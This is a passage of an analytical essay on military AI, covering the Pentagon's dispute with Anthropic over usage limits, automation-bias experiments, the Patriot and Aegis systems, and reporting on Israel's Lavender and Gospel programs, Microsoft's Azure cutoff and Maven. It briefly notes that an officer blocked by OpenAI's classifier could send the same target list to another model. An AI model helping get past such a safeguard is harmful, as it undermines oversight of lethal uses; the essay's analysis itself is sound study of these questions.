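The Pentagon's argument has merit, despite the insults that came with it. Voters can replace a president and Congress can change the law, but nobody elected Amodei or Altman. A company might refuse lawful defence work because its staff or customers disliked a war, and troops who had planned around its software would bear the risk. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a red line. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any role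 in operations beyond its usage policy. If Michael's account is accurate, though, the arrangement was a bad offer, because a commander under missile attack has no time to call a supplier. Even Khlaaf, who criticises the Pentagon's position, worries that private companies are making decisions about warfare that belong to states.

Amodei publicly accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic*, reads his emails to Michael, which became public at the end of June, as a dispute more about whether an AI company may rule out certain uses than about access to Claude. In the emails, Amodei defended Anthropic's limits on other grounds. In January he told Michael that his proposals came from Anthropic's knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". Manufacturers often set limits of this sort, such as an aircraft's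 maximum airspeed, and pilots don't object to them as undemocratic. This defence works well for autonomous weapons, because Anthropic thought Claude too unreliable for them. It works less well for surveillance, where Anthropic also made the political judgment that existing law had not anticipated what AI makes possible.

The emails also suggest that the two sides were fairly close to agreement. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a risk, Michael looked at the company's latest draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

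The Pentagon's appeal to democracy would be stronger if elected representatives could see the contract terms. In July, Senator Warren's office complained in its *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) that the Pentagon had released "no meaningful information about contractual guardrails". Tillipman thinks contracts are the wrong place for these rules because they bind only the signatories, who can change them without public debate. The Pentagon's argument therefore supports limits set by Congress better than it supports having no limits. It also gives no reason to punish a company for declining a sale, since the Pentagon may choose whichever supplier it likes, as Lin noted.

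### What happens after a refusal

The Pentagon did choose other suppliers. Claude had been the only AI system cleared for classified settings, according to Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work*. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX (Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026)). On 10 September Michael said that about 90% of classified AI work had left Anthropic, and he expected the rest to follow within weeks. He also wanted software "for all lawful purposes, in an unconstrained way", according to Constantin's *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (2026).

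Michael's figure covers all classified work, not just targeting. But if it is roughly right, the Pentagon replaced its only cleared supplier in a little over six months. Anthropic's refusal ended most military use of Claude, but there is no evidence that it reduced the use of AI in targeting.

The refusal did bring the terms of military AI contracts into public view. After a user boycott and an open letter from hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees, OpenAI tightened its surveillance clause within days, but it added nothing on targeting.

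OpenAI faces the same competition over its own safeguards. Altman told staff he hoped good models would keep the government interested "even if our safety stack annoys them", but he expected at least one rival, probably xAI, to do whatever the Pentagon wanted. On that view, how much OpenAI can refuse depends on how much better its models are than its rivals'.

Maven does not depend on any one model, so replacing one could take seconds. If OpenAI's classifier blocked an officer's request to rank a list of targets, the officer could send the same list to another company's model. OpenAI would have a log of the refusal but no way of knowing that the other model had ranked the targets.

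## Why people accept a machine's recommendation

No matter which company's model ranks the targets, the broad claim still depends on its fifth premise, that the officer who approves them exercises judgment. Psychologists have studied how people respond to a machine's recommendations since the 1990s, first with students and pilots and more recently with military cadets and doctors.

### What counts as automation bias

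People with automation bias either skip evidence that could contradict a machine or discount it. For example, software might label a warehouse a missile store while the target folder holds a recent photograph of families queuing outside the building. An officer who approves the strike without opening the photograph shows the bias, as does one who sees the photograph but dismisses it because the software is usually right.

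Other habits can lead to the same approval. Complacency means watching a system less closely because it has worked well so far, whether or not it has recommended anything. Anchoring means staying too close to the first figure or opinion one hears, and a colleague's guess can cause it as easily as a computer's. An officer with confirmation bias who believes a warehouse holds missiles looks mainly for evidence that it does.

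Trust in a machine can also be justified. If the software is right nine times in ten and an unaided officer seven times in ten, the officer should usually follow the software, and will sometimes strike the wrong building as a result. A single error therefore doesn't prove bias. Researchers have to show that people did worse with the aid than without it, or that they ignored available evidence that contradicted the aid. To show that people were responding to the machine rather than to advice in general, researchers also need a group that gets the same advice from a person. Few experiments include all of these comparisons.

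In *Automation*, a report to NASA from the late 1990s, the psychologist Linda Skitka distinguishes two kinds of error. People make an error of commission when they follow a machine's wrong instruction, and an error of omission when they overlook a problem because the machine did not report it. An officer who approves a strike on a family home because a model wrongly identified it as a weapons store makes an error of commission. If the software also checks targets against the no-strike list, an officer who overlooks a nearby hospital because there was no warning makes an error of omission. Errors of omission are harder to notice because nothing on the screen prompts anyone to look.

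### Students and pilots in simulated cockpits

In Skitka's first experiment, 80 students flew eight simulated flights. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, watched a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a marker on the map. Half the students also had an automated aid that announced these events. The experimenters told these students that the aid sometimes made mistakes but the gauges and map were always accurate. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave six wrong instructions.

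Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 of the same six (3%) for students without it. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although a glance at the gauges or map would have shown that each was wrong.

Yet the group with the aid did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100, compared with 84 for the group without it. That gain might justify buying the aid. But its users did worst on the events that the aid got wrong, and the reason to have an officer review a target list is to catch the machine's mistakes.

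The students estimated the aid's reliability at about 82%, when it was 94%, so an exaggerated opinion of the aid does not explain the results. Those who felt it had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds.

Skitka then tested remedies on 144 more students, who flew alone or in pairs. Adding a second crew member made no difference, and neither did ordering participants to verify every instruction or displaying the word "Verify" beside each one. Participants who were taught about automation bias followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. The second crew member was looking at the same display while also solving arithmetic problems, conditions somewhat like those in a busy headquarters, so adding another signature to a target list may achieve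 less than it appears to.

Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes simulated flights in which a cockpit display gave a false engine fire warning. The experimenters had reminded the pilots of five other signs of a fire that they could check. Virtually all the pilots shut down an engine anyway, and afterwards they agreed that the message alone was not enough to justify it.

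Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots who felt personally accountable for how they used the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors. The experimenters' attempts to impose accountability had no significant effect. Pilots also tended to "remember" signs of trouble that had never appeared. So an officer's sincere account of why a target looked right is weak evidence that the officer checked.

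### Aircraft silhouettes and simulated drones

Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who worries about decision aids, studied military identification with Kahn in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide within seven or ten seconds whether an aircraft belonged to their own forces or an enemy's. An AI system or a human analyst then gave a recommendation, right or wrong at random, and respondents could change their answer.

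People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after about 20% of the AI's recommendations. The rate rose to 25% among people who knew a little and fell to 16% among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the higher rate among people who knew a little to overconfidence, since a little knowledge can convince people they understand a technology before they learn where it fails. Respondents also changed their answers more often when the task was harder.

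Changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake, because many respondents had good reason to listen to someone else. In practice rounds, respondents correctly identified an average of only 2.65 aircraft out of five, barely better than tossing a coin.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the test in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where respondents could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer, the cadets followed about 8% of the AI's wrong recommendations and the comparison group about 18%, after adjustment for sex, AI background, skill at the task and other differences. Kahn and her co-authors call this the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military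 population. The result supports the view that military training gives some protection against that bias.

The size of that protection is less clear, because the public took the test three years before the cadets did and the experiment could measure only errors of commission. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser, human or AI, was described as extensively tested. The researchers regard this as well-calibrated trust. But the advice was right or wrong at random, so the description was no guide to its quality. Soldiers will hear similar assurances about any system that the Pentagon fields.

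The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, but that figure is probably misleading. Each cadet had five easy rounds, and the AI gave advice in about four rounds out of nine, which makes roughly 520 easy rounds with advice for the whole group. The paper counts 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who kept that answer did not reject any advice. For the same reason, when the AI contradicted a cadet's correct answer, cadets probably followed the AI more than 8% of the time.

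*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports much higher rates of deference. Participants watched eight images flash past, each marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which symbol it had carried, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had told them it could be wrong, and its opinions were random. When it disagreed, the 135 people in the first experiment reversed 58% of their identifications, and the 423 in the second reversed 67%. Accuracy was initially 72% in the first experiment and 65% in the second, and fell to 54% and 41% after the robot disagreed. A silent machine that showed its opinion in a text box was almost as persuasive as a talking humanoid.

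However, these people had no way to check, because the symbol had gone and nobody told them whether their earlier answers were right. When they deferred to the robot, they were guessing that its memory was better than theirs, and in the second experiment they rated it as better at the task than themselves. They were also more reluctant to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse. Holbrook and colleagues stress that they were not modelling real targeting procedures. Still, an officer with a blurred image and one minute per building may be closer to their participants than to Skitka's students, who had reliable gauges they could see.

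Advice can also change people's judgments on questions that have no right answer, such as how many civilian deaths to accept. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, had 62 US military cadets work for three months with a robot or a human adviser in a simulated command centre. The cadets then chose how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. After written advice to minimize total deaths, which meant sacrificing more civilians, 48% changed their answer. Nearly all of these cadets changed it again after the opposite advice. No group answered repeatedly without advice, so some cadets may have changed their answers only because the researchers asked again.

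The robot and the human adviser were equally persuasive. Similarly, West Point cadets changed their answers about as often for a human analyst as for an AI. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be ordinary deference to advice. This deference is still a concern in targeting, because software can produce far more advice than any analyst.

### Doctors with a language model

Most of the advice in these experiments was a short verdict, but a language model can give a page of plausible reasons. The most relevant evidence on how such reasons affect people comes from medicine, where trained professionals also make serious decisions from incomplete records.

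*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in which physicians could consult a language model if they wished. According to the medical newsletter AI-Rx, the physicians each diagnosed six cases, and half of the physicians were offered ChatGPT suggestions in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the cases. These physicians scored 73.3% for accuracy, against 84.9% for those offered error-free suggestions. Because the trial compared bad advice with good advice, it cannot show whether the physicians would have done better alone.

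Experience helps people resist a machine's wrong recommendations, but only partly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists and a simulated AI system. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the system's suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and people might come to trust a targeting system in a similar way if it did well on easy cases. In a smaller study of 20 radiology residents, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found automation bias much less likely at the higher level of training.

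Asking a machine to explain its recommendation can make people more likely to accept a wrong one. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested ways of helping people rate answers. When the model was wrong, raters who saw its verdict along with its reasoning or stated confidence did significantly worse than raters with no help. Raters who saw only the evidence or only the verdict did not do significantly worse. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, also notes that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations, and that people defer more when an answer is harder to verify. Finding out what a building is for may take an analyst days, far longer than a pilot needs to check a gauge.

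### People who trust the machine too little

Some people make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, and reject a machine's advice even when it is more reliable than their own judgment. According to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning in one randomized study, even though the model did well by itself. The physicians evidently left good advice unused. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, compared the notes of doctors with and without a language model's help and found no sign that those with help had simply adopted the model's assessments.

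The US Air Force has reported that software outperformed people at planning simulated operations. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* describes the experiment, held in Las Vegas in 2025 with American, British and Canadian staff. People took about 19 minutes to produce plans, 48% of which were workable. The best software took less than a minute, and 97% of its plans were workable. One initially sceptical lieutenant came to treat the software's output as "a good foundation" to build on.

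Henley writes for the Air Force, and the comparison makes the software look somewhat better than it is. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) notes that the 97% figure is for the best of several tools, in a scenario that Air Force training does not usually cover. Even so, a gap this large suggests that staff who insisted on their own plans would often have done worse.

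However, the result applies much less to identifying targets than to planning. Software can test a plan against known facts such as an aircraft's range and fuel, but no such calculation can establish whether a warehouse holds missiles.

Speed also makes review harder, because nobody can carefully check thousands of solutions an hour. In an earlier round of the same series, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. An American general quoted in Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can* said that the mistakes in such plans were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather, and concluded that a person would have to check every plan for the foreseeable future.

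Too much scepticism can also kill people. If software correctly warns that a building has become a school and an officer overrules it, the strike could kill children. A force needs staff who can tell when the machine is wrong, and general advice to trust it less does not give them that skill.

### Patriot and Aegis

Two American air-defence systems show how organizations can make their staff more or less likely to rely on a machine. The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis track aircraft and missiles by radar, and both can identify threats and fire without a person's approval. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares how the two services use them.

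The Army treated automatic engagement as Patriot's normal mode because crews have very little time to stop a ballistic missile. Critics later faulted the Army's training for relying more on rote drills than on judgment. Patriot had also earned a good reputation in the 1991 Gulf War. Crews learned to react quickly and trust the system.

That made some sense against missiles, but in the Iraq war of 2003 friendly flights far outnumbered missile attacks. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites an official review that counted nine missile attacks and 41,000 aircraft sorties in the first 30 days. If Patriot had mistaken one sortie in a thousand for a missile, its crews would have faced 41 false alarms and nine real attacks.

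Patriot missile crews shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people. According to Breaking Defense, these were two of only 11 launches, and the F-18 was hit after the Army had introduced measures meant to put people firmly in control. In some of the friendly-fire incidents, Patriot was in a mode that required a person to confirm the engagement, and the person did so. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for 35 years, wrote that an automated system with a badly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system".

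The Navy taught its crews to doubt Aegis. Several sailors worked on identifying each radar contact, and training material warned them that parts of the system might malfunction. These precautions did not prevent disaster either. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly shown a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian boats and expected an attack, reported a descending military one.

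The comparison supports the idea that training and procedure shape how far people rely on a machine, but it rests on a handful of accidents in very different conditions. Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) instead traces both the Vincennes and the 2003 shootings to contractors who wrote the software without understanding how crews would use it. Better-trained operators can do little about a fault like the one in another Patriot failure, in which the system lost track of incoming missiles after running for too long. Specialists had already written a fix but did not hurry to install it because they assumed crews would restart the computer more often.

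### How much carries over to a targeting staff

There appears to be no published experiment in which serving officers reviewed targets nominated by a language model. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) warn in *Stop Saying "AI"* that criticisms of one kind of military AI do not always apply to another. For both reasons, the exact percentages from cockpit and hospital studies are not reliable forecasts of how officers would review a target list.

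Unlike Holbrook's participants, the officers can ask a colleague, request a new image or wait a day, and they know that lives depend on the answer. But staff who approve a strike may never find out what a ruined building contained, whereas a pilot soon learns whether an engine was really on fire. Without that feedback, the staff can't learn which of the model's recommendations to doubt.

A more accurate model could also make operators less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review in which Lyell and Coiera found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. The West Point results give some support to Horowitz's hope that training will protect operators, but that training would have to keep working after months in which the software was nearly always right.

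### A thousand nominations

Suppose a model nominates 1,000 buildings and 100 of them are wrong. A reviewer who catches 80% of the mistakes lets 20 wrong targets through, and one who catches 20% lets 80 through. In both cases, a human would be on record as having approved every strike. If both reviewers also approve all 900 valid targets, wrong buildings make up about 2% of the first reviewer's approved list and 8% of the second's.

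A more accurate model may reduce wrong strikes by less than its error rate suggests. Suppose a new version gets only 20 nominations wrong, but the careful reviewer relaxes and now catches only 20% of them. The model makes a fifth as many mistakes as before, but 16 wrong targets still get through, compared with 20 previously.

The calculation so far assumes that the reviewer can find out the truth, but often the reviewer checks the same database that the model used. Suppose 80 of the original 100 mistakes come from an old record that lists buildings as military after the army has moved out, while in the other 20 the model misread a report. A reviewer who checks the first 80 against that record will find each one confirmed. Even if the reviewer catches 80% of the misreadings, or 16 mistakes, 84 wrong targets get through.

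| Review of 1,000 nominations | Mistakes caught | Wrong targets approved | Wrong share of approved targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 100 | 10% |
| Careless, with separate evidence | 20 | 80 | 8.2% |
| Careful, with separate evidence | 80 | 20 | 2.2% |
| Careful, with the model's own record | 16 | 84 | 8.5% |

The careful reviewer with the faulty record does slightly worse than the careless one with good evidence. Automation bias plays no part in this because the careful reviewer did check, so training against it would not help.

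More reviewers would not help much either. Let *W* be the number of wrong nominations, *s* the share of them that come from the faulty record, *c* the share of the remaining mistakes that each reviewer catches, and *n* the number of reviewers. If the reviewers work separately, the number of wrong targets that get through is

*W* × [*s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *c*)^*n*]

A second careful reviewer cuts the wrong targets from 20 to 4 when the evidence is separate (*s* = 0), but only from 84 to about 81 when the record is shared (*s* = 0.8). In the shared case, the number never falls below 80 however many people sign, but each signature makes the list look safer. A commander who believes the first review was independent would expect about 2% of the approved targets to be wrong, when the real figure is more than 8%.

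A check is independent only if it could come out differently when the machine is wrong. A new photograph of the building or a call to someone who knows the street is independent in this sense, but a second language model given the same reports is not. Vetting by outside intelligence agencies is valuable if they have their own sources, and much less valuable if they consult the database that produced the nomination.

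Procedures can make analysts more likely to check a recommendation independently. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think for a while before they see a recommendation, a method that reduced overtrust in an experiment on planning healthy meals. In targeting, an analyst would write down what a building appears to be before seeing the model's label. This would reduce automation bias and anchoring, but the analyst would still need good evidence. If the only record in the folder wrongly lists the building as a barracks, an analyst who has never seen the model's label will also identify it as one.

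## AI-nominated targets in Gaza, Syria and Somalia

After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, Israeli intelligence officers used a program called Lavender to pick out suspected militants in Gaza. For *‘Lavender’*, published by +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call, Abraham (2024) interviewed six officers who had served in the war and had used AI to find people to kill. Officers say that about one name in ten on the list they worked from was wrong.

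### How Lavender scored people

Lavender gave almost every one of Gaza's 2.3 million residents a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The army trained the software on information about known militants. It identified features they shared and searched for those features in everyone else. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, describes a very similar machine. Its examples of suspicious features include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant and often changing phones or addresses.

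Human Rights Watch (2024) examined a lecture by the unit's head of AI and concluded that Lavender, or a tool built on the same technology, used "positive unlabeled learning". This method trains an algorithm on confirmed examples of one group, here militants, but no confirmed examples of civilians. The algorithm then estimates who else belongs to the group.

Officers set the threshold score above which a person became a target. At the peak, about 37,000 people were above it. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that commanders constantly demanded more targets, and that when there weren't enough, officers lowered the threshold and attacked. At the lower threshold, Lavender at times marked police officers and civil defence workers.

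The error rate comes from a check about two weeks into the war, when intelligence staff reviewed a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked and found that 90% had ties to Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the lists without looking at the underlying intelligence. But the sample provides little evidence about people who score below the threshold in use at the time. Suppose 1,000 people score above 90 and 900 of them are militants. If lowering the threshold to 80 adds another 1,000 people, 600 of them militants, the error rate for the whole list rises from 10% to 25%.

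The result also depended on who counted as a militant. One source who had worked with the data scientists said the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he considered civilians. Training on their communications made Lavender more likely to mark other civilians.

### Twenty seconds per name

Before a strike on a suspected junior militant, an officer checked that the target was a man, usually by listening to the target's voice. The army assumed that any woman on the list was there by mistake, because the armed groups have no women in their military wings. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

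This check used separate evidence, but a male voice could not show whether the speaker was the militant. According to B., most of Lavender's mistakes came from militants who had given their phone to a son, an older brother or some other man, and the check could not catch these. Nor could it catch cases where Lavender mistook someone for a militant with the same name and nickname.

Automation bias explains only part of this. Officers checked more carefully at first and relaxed once Lavender seemed right most of the time. But the sources also said the army told them, in effect, to treat Lavender's output as an order. Training individual officers to be more sceptical would not have changed that policy.

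At 20 seconds each, one officer could clear 37,000 names in about 206 hours. A staff of 100 could spend an hour on each name and finish in 37 ten-hour days, so lack of time is a weaker excuse than it seems. An hour might not have been enough, though, since the army's older procedure for approving such a target was long and complicated. Another of Abraham's sources defended the 20-second checks on different grounds, saying that a junior militant did not justify the manpower.

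People also set the limit on civilian deaths. Two of the sources said in the first weeks the army permitted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, and on several occasions more than 100 for a senior commander. The limit for junior militants went up and down, and B. said it dropped to five for a time.

These limits probably mattered more than Lavender's mistakes. An officer called A. gave the example of a house with one militant and ten civilians. If 1,000 strikes hit such houses, and 100 of the targets are not militants, 10,100 civilians die. A flawless Lavender would prevent the 100 mistaken strikes and save 1,100 of them, about 11%. But the army could hardly have carried out so many of these strikes without the software. Its earlier lists for strikes on homes held a few dozen senior militants, few enough for staff to investigate each one.

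### What the military denies

The Israeli military rejected the main claims in a statement that The Guardian published in full as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). The table lists each claim, the number of officers behind it, and the military's reply.

| Claim | Made by | The military's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender marked about 37,000 people | Four officers | It is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people to attack |
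| An officer spent about 20 seconds on a target | One officer | Analysts must examine every target independently |
| Up to 15 or 20 civilians could die for one junior militant | Two officers | Commanders weigh the expected harm for each strike |
| Aircraft used only unguided bombs on junior militants | Three officers | The clear majority of munitions are guided |

In the second and third replies, the military mostly states what its rules require, while the officers described what people did. The military could be describing its rules accurately even if staff ignored them. The last reply is about munitions in general, so it does not contradict a claim about one class of target.

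The military also said it has no AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". That is hard to believe because the head of AI at Unit 8200 said in his February 2023 lecture that his unit had such a tool and first used it in 2021. He added that people make the final decisions. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

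There is therefore good evidence that the software existed and scored people. The evidence for how officers used it is weaker because it is anonymous testimony, some of it from only one or two people. Fortune (2024) reports that +972 shared its accounts with the Guardian, so the Guardian's coverage does not add a second set of witnesses. Human Rights Watch could not document when or where the military used its tools, or how far it combined them with other intelligence. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, says that nobody can fully verify the claims unless the military opens its systems. It concludes from the available evidence that the military used AI more for speed than for accuracy.

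### The Gospel and the houses

The Gospel, another Israeli program, proposes buildings and other structures to attack. According to Human Rights Watch, these include tunnels, the family homes of suspected militants, and "power targets". Intelligence analysts say the army destroys power targets, which are civilian structures, to shock people into putting pressure on Hamas.

The military is more open about this program and has described it on its website. It says the Gospel helps it find enemy fighters and equipment quickly and reduces civilian casualties, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). By mid-December 2023, Israeli forces had struck more than 22,000 targets in Gaza, many of them selected with AI, but the military has not published what share the Gospel selected. Israeli officers have said that such tools produce as many targets in days as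 staff once did in a year. A former intelligence officer, quoted by The Conversation, called the system "a mass assassination factory".

No account of the Gospel is as detailed as B.'s account of Lavender, so its error rate and the time officers spent reviewing each building it proposed remain unknown. Human Rights Watch says that a person decides separately whether to attack, so it does not class any of these tools as autonomous weapons.

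Lavender is wrong if the person it marks isn't a militant, and the Gospel is wrong if the building it proposes doesn't have the supposed military use. People also move around, so the army needed another program, "Where's Daddy?", before it could act on a Lavender score. It tracked the phones of marked people and alerted an officer when someone seemed to have come home. One source said he once added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

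Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military has a tool that works this way, but considers phone locations too imprecise to show that a particular person is in a particular house. Abraham's sources said bombs sometimes hit a house when the target was not there, because nobody had checked in real time. They agreed with the military that Hamas operates under and among civilian buildings, but said these strikes deliberately hit men at home with their families, where no military activity was taking place.

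The estimates of how many civilians were nearby were also flawed. The military tracked phones to estimate how many people had left each of 620 blocks of Gaza, even though power cuts and damaged networks had taken many phones offline. In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found what looked like data from this system in the source code of a military website. The population figures in that data matched a ten-year-old census.

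### Which computers did the work

No public account appears to establish which servers ran Lavender or the Gospel. The servers did not have to be near a weapon, because scoring 2.3 million people can be done in a data centre and the scores were ready long before an aircraft took off. If the three officers are right about the unguided bombs, the weapons that killed Lavender's targets contained no software. A rule requiring Lavender to run only in the cloud would not have prevented any of these strikes.

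Commercial clouds did support other parts of the work. In July 2024 Colonel Racheli Dembinsky, who commands the army's computing centre, publicly confirmed that the army was using cloud storage and AI services from civilian companies in the war. Responsible Statecraft reports that her slides showed the logos of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure. According to Data Center Dynamics, the army used Amazon's cloud mainly to store surveillance data, which on rare occasions helped confirm air strikes on individuals. It kept more critical data on government systems.

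Mednick, Burke and Biesecker (2025) reported in *Israel’s use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions*, an Associated Press investigation, that the Israeli military also bought access to OpenAI models through Azure. In March 2024 its use of Microsoft and OpenAI technology was nearly 200 times what it had been before the October attack. OpenAI said it had no partnership with the Israeli military and that its policies prohibited customers from using its products to harm people.

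According to an Israeli intelligence officer, the military used Azure to transcribe and translate intercepted calls and messages. He could then search the text, for instance for people giving each other directions, and compare the results with the military's own targeting systems to find a location. This real use in Gaza resembles the hypothetical search for missile stores in the warehouse example. It is not known which OpenAI models the military used or whether their output led to any particular strike.

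One intelligence officer told the Associated Press that he had seen targeting errors caused by faulty machine translation from Arabic to Hebrew. The military says that an Arabic speaker is supposed to check translations, but this requires the extra step of opening the original recording. The AP did not identify the software behind the faulty translations, but it noted that Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, can add words that nobody said.

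Except for Whisper, whose published weights customers can run anywhere, the models OpenAI sells through Azure run in data centres, so this part of the work would have met a cloud-only rule. The Israeli case is therefore a closer precedent for OpenAI's Pentagon agreement than any weapon that carries its own model, although the Pentagon agreement adds classifiers and security-cleared staff.

### Microsoft cuts off a customer

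Microsoft (2025) reviewed its work for the Israeli defence ministry and said in May that it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza. It had interviewed dozens of employees and read documents, but acknowledged that it could not see what customers did on their own servers, or what the ministry did in a government cloud run by other suppliers.

On 6 August the Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. Microsoft opened a second review, and on 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled some of the cloud storage and AI services used by Israel's defense ministry. Smith wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (2025) that the reviewers had not looked at the customer's content and had relied on Microsoft's own accounts, emails and other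 business records, which showed that the ministry was storing data in the Netherlands. He thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of its customer privacy commitments.

The case shows that a supplier can withdraw a cloud service during a war. But Microsoft acted only after journalists had told it where to look, and its stated reason was mass surveillance, not targeting. According to Guardian reporting quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the unit appears to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, about seven weeks before Microsoft acted. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Amazon did not say whether it knew of the plan, but told the Guardian that when customers use its cloud, it does not have "visibility into their workloads" (Business & Human Rights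 Resource Centre).

Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* reports that the completed investigation did not change these findings. The company still sells the ministry cloud and AI services, including translation. It has promised tighter reviews before signing national security contracts and has opened a channel for employees to report concerns anonymously.

OpenAI's classifiers might detect more than Microsoft did, since Microsoft chose not to read its customer's data, but detecting lawful targeting would be no reason to stop it.

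### A vehicle near Barisha

Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind today's Maven Smart System, began by training computer-vision models on drone video. Google was its first major technology partner but withdrew in 2018 after protests, and Palantir replaced it. US forces took the models to Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017. The Pentagon still keeps secret how many strikes the models assisted.

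The journalist Katrina Manson made one of those strikes public in 2026 in a book on Maven. Shabibi (2026) combined Manson's account with a survivor's story in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, an investigation for The Intercept and Airwars, which records civilian harm from military action. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most surveillance focused on the compound. Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack.

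Shabibi says the vehicle was carrying three farm labourers home from an olive press. Two of them, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, died. The third, whom he calls Barakat, lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand. The US military rejected Barakat's claim. It opened a second review after an investigation by NPR, the US public broadcaster, but never released the results.

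If Barakat is telling the truth, Maven worked as intended and correctly identified a vehicle. The fatal mistake was to conclude that the people inside were a threat. Shabibi does not say what the commander knew about them or how long he had to decide. Maven brought the vehicle to his attention, and he might not have attacked it otherwise.

The evidence is stronger for the deaths than for the software's part in them. Barakat spoke to reporters within weeks, but Maven's role became public seven years later, through one book. The military has not published records linking the detection to his vehicle.

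It is not known where the model ran that night. It needed only the video from a surveillance aircraft, which operators can send to a data centre. A person ordered the attack, and helicopters carried it out. A cloud-only rule would not have barred this use of the software, though it could have made a difference if the link had been too slow or had failed.

### How well Maven recognized things

Manson reports that the first Maven models correctly detected fewer than 30% of objects in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times fewer than 10%. In 2024 she reported for Bloomberg that soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps could correctly identify a tank about 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven, which fell below 30% in snow. These figures are dated, since the Pentagon has had years to retrain or replace the models, but there appears to be no newer public comparison with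 human analysts.

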